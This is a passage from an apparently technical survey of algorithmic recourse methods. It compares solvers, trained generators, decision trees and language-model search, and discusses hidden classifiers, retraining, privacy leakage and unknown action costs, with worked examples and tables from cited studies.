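Solvers and searches make the same mistake if they lack some of the constraints. The solver of Ustun and colleagues can limit each feature separately but can't enforce constraints that link several features. On the home-equity data with logistic regression, it recommended actions to 85.9% of refused people, although only 77.8% had any recourse, and 41.1% of refused people received an impossible recommendation. Across the datasets and classifiers, this solver and DiCE gave impossible recommendations to between 2.2% and 57.7% of refused people. On the home-equity data, DiCE also found nothing for 27% to 29% of the people who did have recourse, depending on the classifier.

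A definite answer that no recourse exists is useful to the lender as well as the applicant. The boosted trees and the random forest predict about equally well on the home-equity data, so a lender could choose the boosted trees and leave fewer people without recourse. Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse*, go further and train tree-based classifiers so that recourse exists.

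Reachable sets can also be computed once and reused, without any learning. They depend on what people can do and not on the classifier, so a lender that changes its classifier only has to run the new one on the stored states. Kothari and colleagues developed the method for discrete features. Continuous features would need sampling, which could show only that a person probably has no recourse, not that none exists.

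### Propose, check, and solve the failures

An organisation that can query its classifier can combine the two approaches:

1. The generator proposes recourse for the person.
2. A program works out the person's features afterwards and submits them to the classifier, which takes one query.
3. If the classifier accepts, the person receives the recommendation.
4. If it refuses, the solver takes over and either finds recourse or proves that there is none.

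How much time this saves depends on how often the proposal fails. Naggita and colleagues report how many of the identifier generator's wrong answers would still have changed the decision, which makes it possible to work out the failure rate:

| Test data | Lowest-cost package | Valid but more expensive | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 features, packages that suit more than 10 people | 98.4% | 1.6% | 0% |
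| 50 features, packages that suit more than 10 people | 83.8% | 16.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 features, packages that suit more than 10 people | 63.0% | 32.3% | 4.7% |
| 100 features, all packages | 35.4% | 37.4% | 27.2% |

The generator in the last row scores poorly on exact matches, but the solver would have to handle only the 27.2% of cases where it fails. At 2 seconds per solve, the average wait would be about half a second. If r is the share of failures, the break-even number becomes (M·s + T) / (s(1 − r) − p), ignoring query time. With the invented figures used earlier and r = 0.272, it rises from 47,200 to about 64,900.

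People without recourse always fail the check, so r is at least their share. On the home-equity data, at least 22% of cases would go to the solver. Proving that no change works can also take longer than finding one that does. The program also has to check that each proposed state is permitted, since a classifier may accept an impossible one. Kothari and colleagues give a small feasibility problem for this. They similarly suggest building a partial reachable set for everyone, and the complete set only for people with no accepted state in the partial one.

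The query doesn't detect packages that cost more than necessary, but the values from the proof of lowest cost can limit how large the excess could be. Suppose the generator proposes A and C, at a cost of 5, to person (1,1,0,0), who is missing requirements 3 and 4. Valuing each missing requirement at 2 shows that no valid package costs less than 4, so the excess is at most 1. Finding the best values is a linear program, which is much easier than the full problem. The organisation could then solve the full problem only when the possible excess is large.

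### One decision tree for everyone

*Counterfactual Explanation Trees* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2022) uses a single decision tree instead of solving for each person separately. The tree sorts people into groups by a few tests on their features, and everyone in a group receives the same action. Learning the tree involves both choosing the groups and finding one effective action for each.

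A tree with two questions works well for the seven people in the earlier example who meet requirement 1 but fail at least one other:

| Meets requirement 2? | Meets requirement 4? | Recommendation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A | 3 |
| Yes | No | B | 4 |
| No | Yes | A | 3 |
| No | No | A and C | 5 |

All seven people pass, at an average cost of 3.86, compared with 3.57 for individual solutions and 5 for giving everyone A and C. Only person (1,1,1,0) gets a costlier change than necessary, B instead of C. Anyone can read the whole tree and see why a neighbour received different advice, which isn't possible with a neural network.

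Shared actions often fail on real data. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* tested the method of Kanamori and colleagues on four datasets with three classifiers each. Learning a tree took 151 to 439 seconds on the three smaller datasets, and the shared action failed for 1% to 60% of people. On census data with about 50,000 people, learning exceeded the one-hour limit. The paper's own method, SOGAR, which finds the best trees of a given size, took 26 seconds to 21 minutes, and its actions failed for at most 34% of people. A lender could use a solver for the people whose shared action fails, as in the hybrid.

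Trees need no solved pairs, but their learning time depends on the number of possible actions. SOGAR, for example, calculates the cost and result of every action for every person in advance. Naggita and colleagues use price data for 3,871 foods, which can form nearly 10 billion packages of three, and argue that a neural network is better suited to such large sets of actions.

A tree also makes it easier to compare groups. On the census data, SOGAR produced 4,142 trees with different balances between cost and failure. In 96.4% of them, the sum of average cost and failure rate was higher for women than for men.

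### Search by a language model

Tabei (2026), in *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets*, searches for recourse with a language model, GLM-5.3, without training a generator. The language model receives the person's features and a record of earlier attempts, and proposes five sets of changes per call, each to at most three features. A program rejects changes that break the rules and submits the rest to the classifier. Each resulting set of feature values becomes a possible starting point for further changes. The program picks the next starting point by its average reward, plus a bonus for those it has rarely tried. The reward is higher for sets that the classifier is likely to accept, that need small changes to few features, and that differ from earlier successes.

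Tabei allowed 30 calls per person and tested 100 people from each of four datasets. DiCE was the strongest of the methods compared:

| | Language-model search | DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| People with at least one valid answer | 395 of 400 | 398 of 400 |
| Different valid answers per person | 75.2 | 21.0 |
| Features changed, average per dataset | 3.7 to 4.7 | 1.8 to 2.3 |
| Classifier queries per person | 127 | 10,000 |
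| Time per person | 232 seconds | 1 second |

The many alternatives are useful for someone who wants to choose, but each requires more changes than DiCE's. When Tabei allowed only one change per proposal, the search changed 2.8 features on average, but the number of alternatives fell to 52.5 and the number of people with an answer to 387. The low number of queries could matter if a lender limits them, as DiCE returned nothing when allowed only 1,000 queries.

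The search starts over for each person. It takes 232 seconds per person, so searching for 62 people takes as long as the four hours needed to train a generator on free pairs. It also uses about 88,000 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) per person, or over 4 billion for the 47,200 people in the first example. It is therefore better suited to cases with few people and no examples to train a generator on. It can't prove that recourse doesn't exist, so the five people without an answer may have had none, or the search may have missed it.

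## When the classifier is hidden

The hybrid of generator and solver checks every recommendation against the classifier. A school counsellor or debt adviser may be unable to do this because the college or bank keeps its classifier private. The consequences depend on when the classifier is unavailable.

### Three kinds of access

Most of the generators need the classifier only during training. Naggita and colleagues used it to make their pairs, while CounteRGAN, CARMA, AVCG, PAR and the actor-critic generator of Samoilescu and colleagues were trained using its gradients or outputs. PAR also needs the classifier after training if its optional local search is used. DDAR needs the classifier only when it generates recourse.

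Far fewer methods can be used if the classifier is also hidden during training. The identifier generator can learn from a file of past successes, and the baseline that copies the nearest people can use the same file. GenRe can train its own classifier on labelled cases, but its recourse then satisfies that classifier, and the real one may give a different result.

In an intermediate case, an organisation may be able to submit only a limited number of profiles to the classifier, perhaps because its owner charges for each one. The hybrid's check needs one query per person, and the language-model search by Tabei used 127.

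### Advice that nobody can check

If the classifier can't be queried, nobody learns that a recommendation is invalid until the person has carried it out and applied again. In the test with 100 features, the packages for 27.2% of people were invalid. The hybrid would pass these people to a solver, but a counsellor without access to the classifier would give them the bad advice.

Somebody who knows what the actions do can still catch some mistakes by comparing the generator's recommendations for different people. In the example with four requirements, A moves a person from (1,0,0,0) to (1,1,1,0), so a generator that recommends A and C to someone at (1,0,0,0) should recommend C to someone at (1,1,1,0). If it recommends B instead, at least one of the two recommendations is wrong.

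This comparison can't show that the rule has changed. Suppose the wellness check adds a fifth requirement, a recent eye test, which none of the seven refused people has had and none of the four actions provides. All seven learned answers now fail. If a new action E provides the eye test at a cost of 1, the right answer for each person is their old package plus E, so person (1,0,0,0) should take A, C and E at a cost of 6. The generator can't recommend E, because E doesn't occur in any of its pairs. It also has no pair for people who meet only the original four requirements, because they weren't refused until the rule changed.

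Testing the generator on pairs held back from the same file would not expose the problem, because those pairs also follow the old rule. The generator could score 100% on them while every recommendation failed.

Most rule changes would do less damage, because some people already meet the new requirement and some old actions happen to fulfil it. Suppose 30% of people don't meet the requirement and each action has a 50% chance of fulfilling it, as with the actions Naggita and colleagues generated for the health survey. Packages of one action would fail for 15% of people and packages of two for 7.5%.

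### Recourse after retraining

Lenders also change their classifiers without adding any requirement, by retraining them on newer data. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* cites three earlier studies in which retraining even on the same data invalidated some recourse.

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, computed recourse for one classifier and tested it on a second classifier trained on different data. The German credit data come in an original and a corrected version, the 2,102 Californian small-business loans from 1989 to 2012 allow a comparison over time, and the records of 649 Portuguese students from two schools allow one between places. In the table, cost is the total of the changes in all features, and the last column divides the average cost by the share of recourse that still worked. The classifiers are logistic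 regressions.

| Change in the data | Method | Average cost | Valid on second classifier | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected records | Wachter and colleagues | 1.02 | 54% | 1.9 |
| Corrected records | Ustun and colleagues | 0.85 | 53% | 1.6 |
| Corrected records | ROAR | 3.13 | 94% | 3.3 |
| Different years | Wachter and colleagues | 3.57 | 31% | 11.5 |
| Different years | Ustun and colleagues | 1.50 | 16% | 9.4 |
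| Different years | ROAR | 3.14 | 98% | 3.2 |
| Different school | Wachter and colleagues | 8.37 | 29% | 28.9 |
| Different school | Ustun and colleagues | 5.29 | 43% | 12.3 |
| Different school | ROAR | 10.88 | 67% | 16.2 |

At least 98% of the recourse from each method worked on the first classifier, so nearly all the failures come from the change of classifier. Switching to a classifier trained on the second school's data is a harsher test than ordinary retraining, because no lender would replace its classifier with one trained entirely on another population.

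Upadhyay and colleagues propose ROAR, which alternates between finding the small change in the classifier's weights that would most harm the current recourse and adjusting the recourse to withstand it. Suppose the score is 2 × savings + income − 4 and an applicant has 1 unit of each, which gives −1. The smallest change that reaches the approval threshold of 0 is to raise savings by 0.5. If retraining lowers both weights by 0.1, the score after that change is 1.9 × 1.5 + 0.9 − 4 = −0.25, and the lender refuses again. Raising savings by about 0.63, which is 26% more, would satisfy both versions of the classifier.

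Upadhyay and colleagues say that ROAR doesn't substantially increase costs, but in their figures its recourse cost three to four times as much as the alternatives on the corrected records. ROAR had a lower cost per success on the loans from different years, where the lower-cost recourse usually failed, but on the student records the method of Ustun and colleagues did better by that measure. Counting the harm of a failure, such as a year spent on useless preparation, would favour ROAR.

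People may differ in how much extra effort they would accept for a safer result. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues, 2022) lets each person choose an acceptable failure rate. The method accounts for people following advice inexactly, for instance by getting a slightly smaller raise than recommended, but not for retraining. If such deviations give the score a standard deviation of 0.1, the recommended change must put the score 0.08 above the boundary for a failure rate of 20%, 0.16 for 5% and 0.23 for 1%.

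Robust methods have also performed better when a person's record had missing values. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026), their median validity was 0.856 with one value missing, compared with 0.713 for other methods.

ROAR needs the classifier's weights, or an approximation fitted by querying it, so a counsellor with only a file of records can't use it. A lender could use ROAR to make the training pairs, and the generator would then learn to include the margin. But a margin protects only against a boundary that moves, and increasing A and C further can't substitute for the eye test.

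### Classifiers that are equally good and disagree

Even at a single moment, several classifiers may predict about equally well and still disagree about particular people. Suppose a bank is choosing between two such classifiers. One accepts a certain applicant only if she has at most two credit cards, and the other only if she has at least three, so no number of cards would satisfy both.

Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, published in November, looks for the recourse that does best under the least favourable classifier in a set h₁, …, hₙ:

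minimise maxᵢ loss(hᵢ(x′)) subject to cost(x, x′) ≤ δ

Here δ is the most effort the person can make, and the loss falls as the classifier's score rises. Jabbari's algorithm, ORPM, starts by giving all the classifiers equal weight. It finds the recourse within the effort limit that has the lowest weighted loss, increases the weight of the classifiers that give it low scores, and repeats.

If the loss never exceeds 1 and each step finds the true optimum, the gap to the best possible result after T rounds with n classifiers is at most 2√(ln n / T). With ten classifiers, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 takes about 920 rounds, each of which requires solving an optimisation problem, but recourse can become valid for all the classifiers much sooner.

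In general, this guarantee covers a random choice among the answers from all the rounds. It covers the average of those answers only if the problem is convex, which roughly means that a compromise between two answers is never worse than the two are on average. The credit-card problem is not convex. Choosing at random between two cards and three would satisfy each classifier half the time, but never both at once.

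An organisation that can't see the classifier could train several of its own on labelled cases and recommend only changes that all of them accept. AVCG uses a similar idea to train a generator. This helps if the hidden classifier behaves like those in the set. A more varied set makes that more likely, but Jabbari found that it can also greatly reduce the share of people who have a manageable change that every classifier accepts.

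### Guessing the rule

People who are refused a loan without explanation often try to work out the lender's rule themselves. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, mention a project in which members of the public donated data to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company. They model applicants who observe other people's features and decisions, estimate the classifier from them, and change their features just enough to pass the estimate. The lender has set a stricter rule because it expects people to adapt to its true rule. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the lender's error rate when people have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it.

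A small error in the guess can change the decision for many people. Suppose a lender's threshold is a score of 600, people think it is 595, and nobody is willing to raise their score by more than 50 points. If the lender published the rule, everyone between 550 and 600 would move up to 600 and pass. Instead, they move to 595 or stay where they are, and the lender refuses them all.

Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper, whose records include a social network of its users. Each simulated applicant learned from a sample of other cases. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points with small samples and still about 4 with 4,096 cases. When the samples were small, the lender wrongly refused roughly half of the creditworthy people it would have approved under a published rule.

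They also followed individual users who could see only people up to two links away in the network. One user would have got the loan without changing her features. But nearly all of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and was refused. People with few connections have less to learn from, so hiding the classifier harms them most.

A generator trained on past successes is in a similar position to these applicants, though it may have far more cases. The recourse that requires the least change also moves people only just across the boundary, so a small error in what the generator learned is enough to leave them on the wrong side.

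Hiding the classifier can also make the lender's decisions less accurate in the long run. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who respond to a weighted average of a lender's past classifiers because they can't see the current one. Hiding it can multiply the worst-case number of wrong decisions by 1/(1 − γ), where γ sets how much weight people give to older classifiers, so γ = 0.9 gives a factor of ten.

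### When many people follow the same advice

The changes to the classifier discussed so far had nothing to do with recourse. But if thousands of people act on similar advice, they change the data on which the lender trains its next classifier. Altmeyer, Angela and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*. In each of 50 rounds, a group equal to 5% of the people in the unfavourable class received recourse and carried it out, and the classifier was retrained on the altered data. The simulations tested five methods of searching for recourse on four artificial datasets of 1,000 cases each and three real ones cut down to 5,000.

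The data and the classifier changed significantly in most of the experiments. On artificial data where the two classes overlap, the final classifier classified up to nearly 25% of people differently from the original. On credit-card default data, the F-score, a measure of accuracy on people held out of training, fell by more than 10 percentage points on average.

This happens because most recourse stops just past the boundary. The people who follow it form a cluster there with favourable labels, so the next classifier moves its boundary towards the refused group, and the next people need smaller changes. Altmeyer and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends to more and more people who are less and less likely to repay. The bank might then stop offering recourse, leaving later applicants worse off.

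This result assumes that the lender records everyone who carries out recourse as creditworthy. If the lender instead records what happens to them, the boundary can move the other way. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* gives the example of a company that screens software engineers partly by their activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, which applicants can fake with automatic tools. Suppose 80 of the 100 active applicants are qualified. The company advises others to become active, and 200 do, of whom 20 are qualified. Only 100 of the 300 active applicants are then qualified, so a retrained classifier that requires at least a one-half probability of being qualified refuses them all, including the 80 who were qualified from the start. If the company had marked all the newly active applicants as qualified, the qualified share would be 93%.

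The paper calls recourse performatively valid if it still works after this kind of retraining. Advice that really makes people better engineers, such as earning a master's degree, can meet this standard. In the paper's experiments, recourse aimed at real improvement stayed valid across a wide range of conditions, while counterfactual explanations often did not.

Altmeyer and colleagues reduced the shifts by moving people further into the accepted group, most simply by requiring a score of 0.9 instead of 0.5. These remedies were clearly useful on the artificial data and less so on the real data, and they require larger changes from each person in order to protect everyone else.

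The simulation ran a separate search for each person. A trained generator might cause larger shifts, since it can reach more people and often gives many of them the same package. It could also distort the data used to train later generators. If a generator recommends D to everyone with the profile (1,0,0,0), the only new successes for that profile will be people who took D, and the next generator will favor D even more strongly.

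### What published recourse gives away

A lender that hides its classifier but recommends recourse to applicants still reveals part of the classifier, perhaps without realizing it. The recourse that takes the least effort lies just across the decision boundary, so a large enough collection of recommendations shows roughly where the boundary is. A generator trained on pairs produced by a solver reveals even more, because it is an approximate copy of the rule that anyone who has it can query about any profile.

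Recourse can also expose the people in the training data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was used to train a model. Membership can be sensitive, for example when the data consist of arrest records. Earlier attacks that used recourse generally required access to the model, so a lender could defend against them by limiting queries.

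*Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) showed that released recourse, together with some general data about the population, can be enough to infer who was in the training data. The paper measured success as the chance of ranking a random member of the training data above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result was between 0.60 and 0.69 on COMPAS, which had only 6,172 arrest records, and between 0.49 and 0.53 on three larger datasets.

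Babaei and colleagues conclude that realistic recourse leaks more than recourse that makes the smallest possible change. Their results only partly support this, because the highest figure, 0.69, came from the search of Wachter and colleagues, which doesn't aim for realism. None of the four methods Babaei and colleagues tested was a trained generator. The risk is more direct when a method recommends the state of a real accepted person, because the recommendation is then that person's record.

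One suggested defence is differential privacy, which adds a calculated amount of randomness so that including or leaving out any one person barely changes the probability of any output. *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) develops recourse methods of this kind that aim to keep the loss of accuracy reasonable. Small datasets carry the highest risk, but they also need more randomness relative to their size, so the protection reduces accuracy most for them.

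### Audits, expiry dates and promises

An organisation with a small number of queries can use them to audit the generator. It draws a random sample of the generator's recommendations and submits the resulting profiles to the classifier. If 27 out of 100 fail, the true failure rate is probably between 19% and 36%. Even a small audit can detect a serious problem. If 30% of all recommendations were invalid, the chance that a random sample of 20 would all pass is less than one in a thousand.

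An organisation that cannot query the classifier can follow up with the people it advised, but it has to ask a random selection of them, because people who succeeded may be more likely to report back.

Expiry dates remove outdated pairs. Suppose a file contains 300 pairs for the profile (1,0,0,0) from before the eye test became compulsory and 100 from afterwards. A generator trained on all of them will give the old package a probability of 75% and recommend it. Dropping pairs older than the latest rule change fixes this, but leaves fewer training examples. The organisation also has to know when the rule changed, and a sudden rise in failures among recent cases may be its only clue.

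A lender can protect applicants from changes to its classifier by promising to honour its advice. Upadhyay and colleagues consider it critical that a lender approve anyone who reapplies after fully carrying out the recommended changes. The promise moves the risk from the applicant to the lender, which then has a reason to give robust advice. On the small-business loans, the lender would have to overrule its new classifier for 84% of the recommendations from Ustun and colleagues' method and 2% of those from ROAR. An outside adviser can't make this promise because it doesn't decide who gets a loan.

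The lender would also have to decide what it owes to people who do only part of what it recommended. In *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations*, Zhou (2023) describes a borrower who is told to pay down four credit cards, can afford to pay down only two, and then asks again. Zhou proves that if the method always returns the closest acceptable state, stopping partway and asking again never increases the total effort. A method that searches at random may recommend something unrelated the second time, which wastes the earlier effort, and in the worst case its recommendations repeat in a cycle. A trained generator also lacks this guarantee, because its recommendations for the two states may be inconsistent.

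### Recourse from a few dozen queries

If the classifier can be queried only a limited number of times for each person, a search that uses few queries can replace or correct the generator. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the classifier's answer at any profile and the uncertainty of that estimate. The method first queries up to 30 profiles. It then repeatedly queries the profile with the greatest estimated improvement, taking into account its distance from the person and from the estimated boundary, and adds the classifier's answer to the model. It stops when it no longer finds closer recourse.

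In tests on eight datasets with random-forest classifiers, ACE used 54 to 78 queries on average and always found valid recourse, while its competitors typically used hundreds or thousands. The tests repeated the search for the same few people with different random starts. ACE used fewer queries but sometimes recommended larger changes. For one person in the diabetes data, it needed 71 queries on average and its recommended changes added up to 49.6 across all features, while a method called Growing Spheres used about 28,000 queries and its changes added up to 12.5.

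ACE starts again for each person, so 1,000 people would take about 65,000 queries at 65 each. If a generator proposes recourse first and ACE runs only for the 27.2% of proposals that fail the check, the total falls to about 18,700 queries, with 1,000 for the checks and about 17,700 for ACE. However, ACE returns target values for features, not high-level actions.

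## When the costs of actions are unknown

A counsellor's file may list the programmes people joined but not how much money, time or effort each one took. The identifier generator of Naggita and colleagues can learn from such a file, but costs still determine what it recommends, because somebody's costs determined the packages it learned from.

### Costs inside the labels

The seven solved cases in the earlier example come from costs of 3 for action A, 4 for B, 2 for C and 6 for D. Somebody who has the seven answers and knows what each action fulfils can work out that A and C each cost no more than B, that B costs no more than A and C together, and that A and C together cost no more than D. But costs of 10, 11, 9 and 100 would have produced the same answers, so nobody can tell from them whether A and C together cost 5 or 19, or whether the unit is dollars or hours. An organisation that has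 only identifiers can't work out even these limits.

The answers may also be wrong for a person with different costs. Suppose C is an evening course, and a single parent would have to pay for childcare to attend, which raises its cost from 2 to 5. At profile (1,0,0,0), A and C together cost this parent 8, so D, which costs 6, is better. The generator still recommends A and C because its input contains the parent's features but not the parent's costs.

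Naggita and colleagues gave everybody in a dataset the same cost table, which for the foods listed either prices or calories. For the person told to eat cream of tartar and tuna, the lowest-price package was also the best for 105 other people, and the lowest-calorie package was the best for 25 others. An organisation could train one generator on each set of answers and let people choose between the two. Somebody who cares about both price and calories would need a third set of answers, made with an exchange rate between dollars and calories. Naggita and colleagues leave such combinations to future work.

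A shared cost table can also make advice look fairer than it is. In the body-mass data, the average cost of the recommended foods varied by 5.6% between groups defined by race, age and gender, while the cost of feature-by-feature recourse varied by 41%. Naggita and colleagues conclude that the food recommendations are fairer, but their calculation leaves out any extra difficulty one group may have in obtaining the same foods.

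### Why a rare choice may not be a costly one

Records of what people did might seem to reveal their costs, and DDAR relies on this when it treats common moves as cheap. Suppose a file contains 100 people with the profile (1,0,0,0), of whom 90 took A and C and 10 took D. Several histories would produce this file:

- Everybody considered D, and 90 people found it too much effort.
- Only 10 people had heard of D, and all of them preferred it.
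- D was available in one district, where 10 of the people lived.
- The counsellor suggested D to 10 people and never mentioned it to the others.

A cost based on frequency would be 2.30 for D and 0.11 for A and C in all four cases. D is poor advice for most people in the first case, but in the other three, everybody who had a real choice may have preferred D.

More records wouldn't help unless they also listed the options each person knew about and could use, which a counsellor could note at the time. Even then, a choice shows only that one option was better for that person than another, not by how much. The counsellor may also have suggested D only to people likely to do well on it, which is the selection problem described earlier. Suggesting D to a random half of the next applicants would avoid that problem.

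### Groups with different actions

Naggita and colleagues tested unequal availability of actions on two artificial datasets, each with five groups of people. In the first, each group could use only its own subset of actions, but the subsets were similar in quality because every action had a 0.5 probability of fulfilling any given requirement. The second was the dataset described earlier, in which the actions got better from group 0 to group 4.

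| Group | Accuracy, similar actions | Accuracy, unequal actions | Margin of error, unequal actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 88.0% | 4.4 points |
| 1 | 87.1% | 77.1% | 2.1 points |
| 2 | 87.5% | 80.2% | 1.6 points |
| 3 | 84.7% | 87.3% | 1.2 points |
| 4 | 88.6% | 93.1% | 0.9 points |

The gap between the best and worst group was 4 points when the groups had similar actions and 16 points when the quality of their actions differed. The labels were the solver's best answers for every group, so biased records didn't cause the gap. A more likely cause is that people with weaker actions need longer packages.

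Group 0 has the worst actions, so its 88% accuracy is surprisingly high. The margin of error suggests that most of the group is missing from the test set. With the usual formula for a 95% interval, a margin of 4.4 points at 88% accuracy implies about 210 test people, but a fifth of group 0 would be about 2,640. The same calculation gives about 1,570 of an expected 2,850 people for group 1, and nearly everybody for groups 3 and 4. It also gives the right size for the test set with 50 features. Naggita and colleagues probably removed rare packages from this data, as they did in other experiments, and people with poor actions more often need a rare package. If so, the 88% describes about 8% of group 0, and the true gap between the groups is wider than the table shows.

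People's profiles in this data are random and contain no information about their group. The generator presumably reached these accuracies because it received the group as an input or was trained separately for each group. A file that doesn't record which actions each person could use would mix the groups together.

### Asking experts which change is harder

Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, estimate costs from comparisons. They point out that even experts would struggle to put a number on the difficulty of raising one's income, but could easily judge that it is harder than opening another bank account. Their method uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into scores:

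pᵢⱼ = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of comparisons in which people judge feature i harder to change than feature j, and βᵢ is the cost of changing feature i. If eight out of ten experts judge income harder to change than the number of accounts, the cost of changing income is higher by ln(8/2) = 1.39.

The comparisons determine only the differences between costs. Suppose three features have costs of 1, 1 and 1.5. Changing the first two together costs 2, so changing the third alone is better. If we subtract 1 from every cost, the predicted comparisons stay the same, but the first two changes together cost 0 and the third costs 0.5, so changing the first two is better. We therefore can't tell from the experts' answers whether two easy changes are better than one hard one. That depends on an assumption about costs that the fitting procedure makes before it uses any comparisons.

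Rawal and Lakkaraju simulated all the expert answers in their experiments by drawing a random probability for each pair of features. These probabilities may be inconsistent with the model. If income is harder to change than debt in 80% of comparisons, and debt is harder to change than the number of accounts in 80%, the model implies that income is harder to change than the number of accounts in 94%, but the random draw for that pair could be any probability.

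Their method, which gives shared rules to whole subgroups, had the lowest average cost on all three datasets with each of three classifiers. On bail records with a neural network, its cost was 2.45 and its advice worked for 97% of people, compared with 8.43 and 91% for FACE. However, the method minimises this same cost, so a low figure was to be expected. A study with 21 participants tested whether people could detect racial bias from the rules, but it didn't test the costs.

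### Offering several options

An adviser who doesn't know a person's costs can offer several options. Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions*, assume that the person will take the lowest-cost option, and look for the set of options that makes this cost as low as possible on average. For example, three options might have costs of (1,5,3) or (5,1,3), with equal probability. Each option costs 3 on average, but a person offered the first two can always choose one that costs 1.

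| Options offered | Cost to a person with the first profile | Cost to a person with the second profile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Option 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Option 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Options 1 and 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Options 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every single option has an average cost of 3, so a method that must choose one has no reason to prefer any of them. Offering the first two together reduces the average to 1. In general, Yadav and colleagues draw M possible cost functions C₁, …, C_M and choose the set of options S that minimises

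(1/M) Σᵢ min over s in S of cost(x, s; Cᵢ)

They call this the expected minimum cost. To draw a cost function, the program picks a random subset of features that the person is willing to change and gives each a random preference score. A change has a higher cost if it takes more steps, such as going from high school to a bachelor's degree and then a master's, or if it moves the person past more of the population. A high preference score lowers the cost. The search starts with ten options, repeatedly alters two features of each, and replaces an option only if that lowers the expected minimum cost.

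Yadav and colleagues call a simulated user satisfied if the best option costs less than 1 under that user's hidden cost function. Each method could query the classifier up to 5,000 times.

| Method | Satisfied, census income | Satisfied, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Expected minimum cost | 72.6% | 82.2% |
| Ustun and colleagues | 49.9% | 65.8% |
| FACE, better version | 25.3% | 12.2% |
| DiCE | 2.5% | 0.4% |

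The options have to differ in ways that matter to people. Yadav and colleagues' basic search satisfied 49.8% of users when it minimised the expected minimum cost, but none when it made the options as different from one another as possible. Three options were enough for good results, and so were 20 sampled cost functions instead of 1,000.

The hidden cost functions came from the same distribution as the ones used in the search, which favours the method. The method also did well when the two distributions differed, for example when the search counted steps and the users' costs depended on percentiles. However, Yadav and colleagues chose the formulas for both. In a further test, human annotators read the features and preference scores of 100 simulated users and chose between two methods as if they were that user. They preferred the new method's recourse in 57% of cases and that of Ustun and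 colleagues in 25%. This shows that the advice suits the stated preferences, but real applicants may not have such preferences.

A trained generator can also return several answers, but the most probable ones may not give a useful choice. Suppose that for person (1,0,0,0), an identifier generator assigns a probability of 40% to "A and C", 35% to "A and B" and 25% to D. The top two both require A, so neither helps somebody who can't do A. Offering "A and C" with D would be better, but choosing that pair requires knowing what the identifiers stand for.

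### Asking the person

*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, the 2022 paper whose network imitates a tree search, asks the applicant instead of guessing. The paper reports lower costs after only a handful of questions. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2024), in *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation*, keep track of every cost function that is consistent with the answers so far. They assume that moving from x₀ to x costs

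(x − x₀)ᵀ A (x − x₀)

where A is an unknown matrix. Its diagonal entries are the costs of changing single features, and its other entries allow changes to make each other easier or harder. Each question shows the applicant two accepted states and asks which they would rather work towards. The answer rules out some of the matrices. The program picks the question that comes closest to cutting through the centre of those that remain, so that either answer removes a large part.

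Suppose the cost of a plan is a·s² + b·e², where s and e are the rises in an applicant's savings and earnings in thousands, and a and b are unknown numbers between 0 and 1. The applicant needs a total rise of 3. With no other information, the worst case is a = b = 1, and the plan with the lowest cost in that case raises savings and earnings by 1.5 each.

The program then asks whether she would rather save 2 thousand more or earn 1 thousand more. If she prefers saving, 4a can't be more than b, so the worst remaining case is a = 0.25 and b = 1. The best plan is now to save 2.4 thousand more and earn 0.6 thousand more, at a worst-case cost of 1.8, compared with 2.81 for the original plan. If she prefers earning, a = b = 1 is still the worst case, so the advice stays the same. One version of the method uses the worst case, and another uses the centre of the remaining matrices, which changes with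 either answer.

Nguyen and colleagues tested both versions with five questions per person. The table gives average costs under the hidden true matrix, and those in the last two columns are for a path of several steps.

| Data | Wachter and colleagues | Five questions, one step | FACE | Five questions, path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| German credit | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
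| Bank | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 0.82 |
| Students | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 1.04 |

The method's advantage ranges from none to a two-thirds reduction. With ten questions each, it did about as well as the 2022 method on census data (1.76 against 1.78) and better on Give Me Some Credit (0.81 against 0.96). In that comparison the true cost was the sum of the changes, which neither method assumed.

A program answered all the questions, using the true costs. A real applicant would have to compare two complete profiles that may differ in many features, and might give contradictory answers. Nguyen and colleagues propose allowing for a fixed share of wrong answers, but admit that leading solvers can't handle the resulting problem. Questions with more than two options narrowed the possibilities faster, though they are harder to answer.

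### A generator that takes preferences as an input

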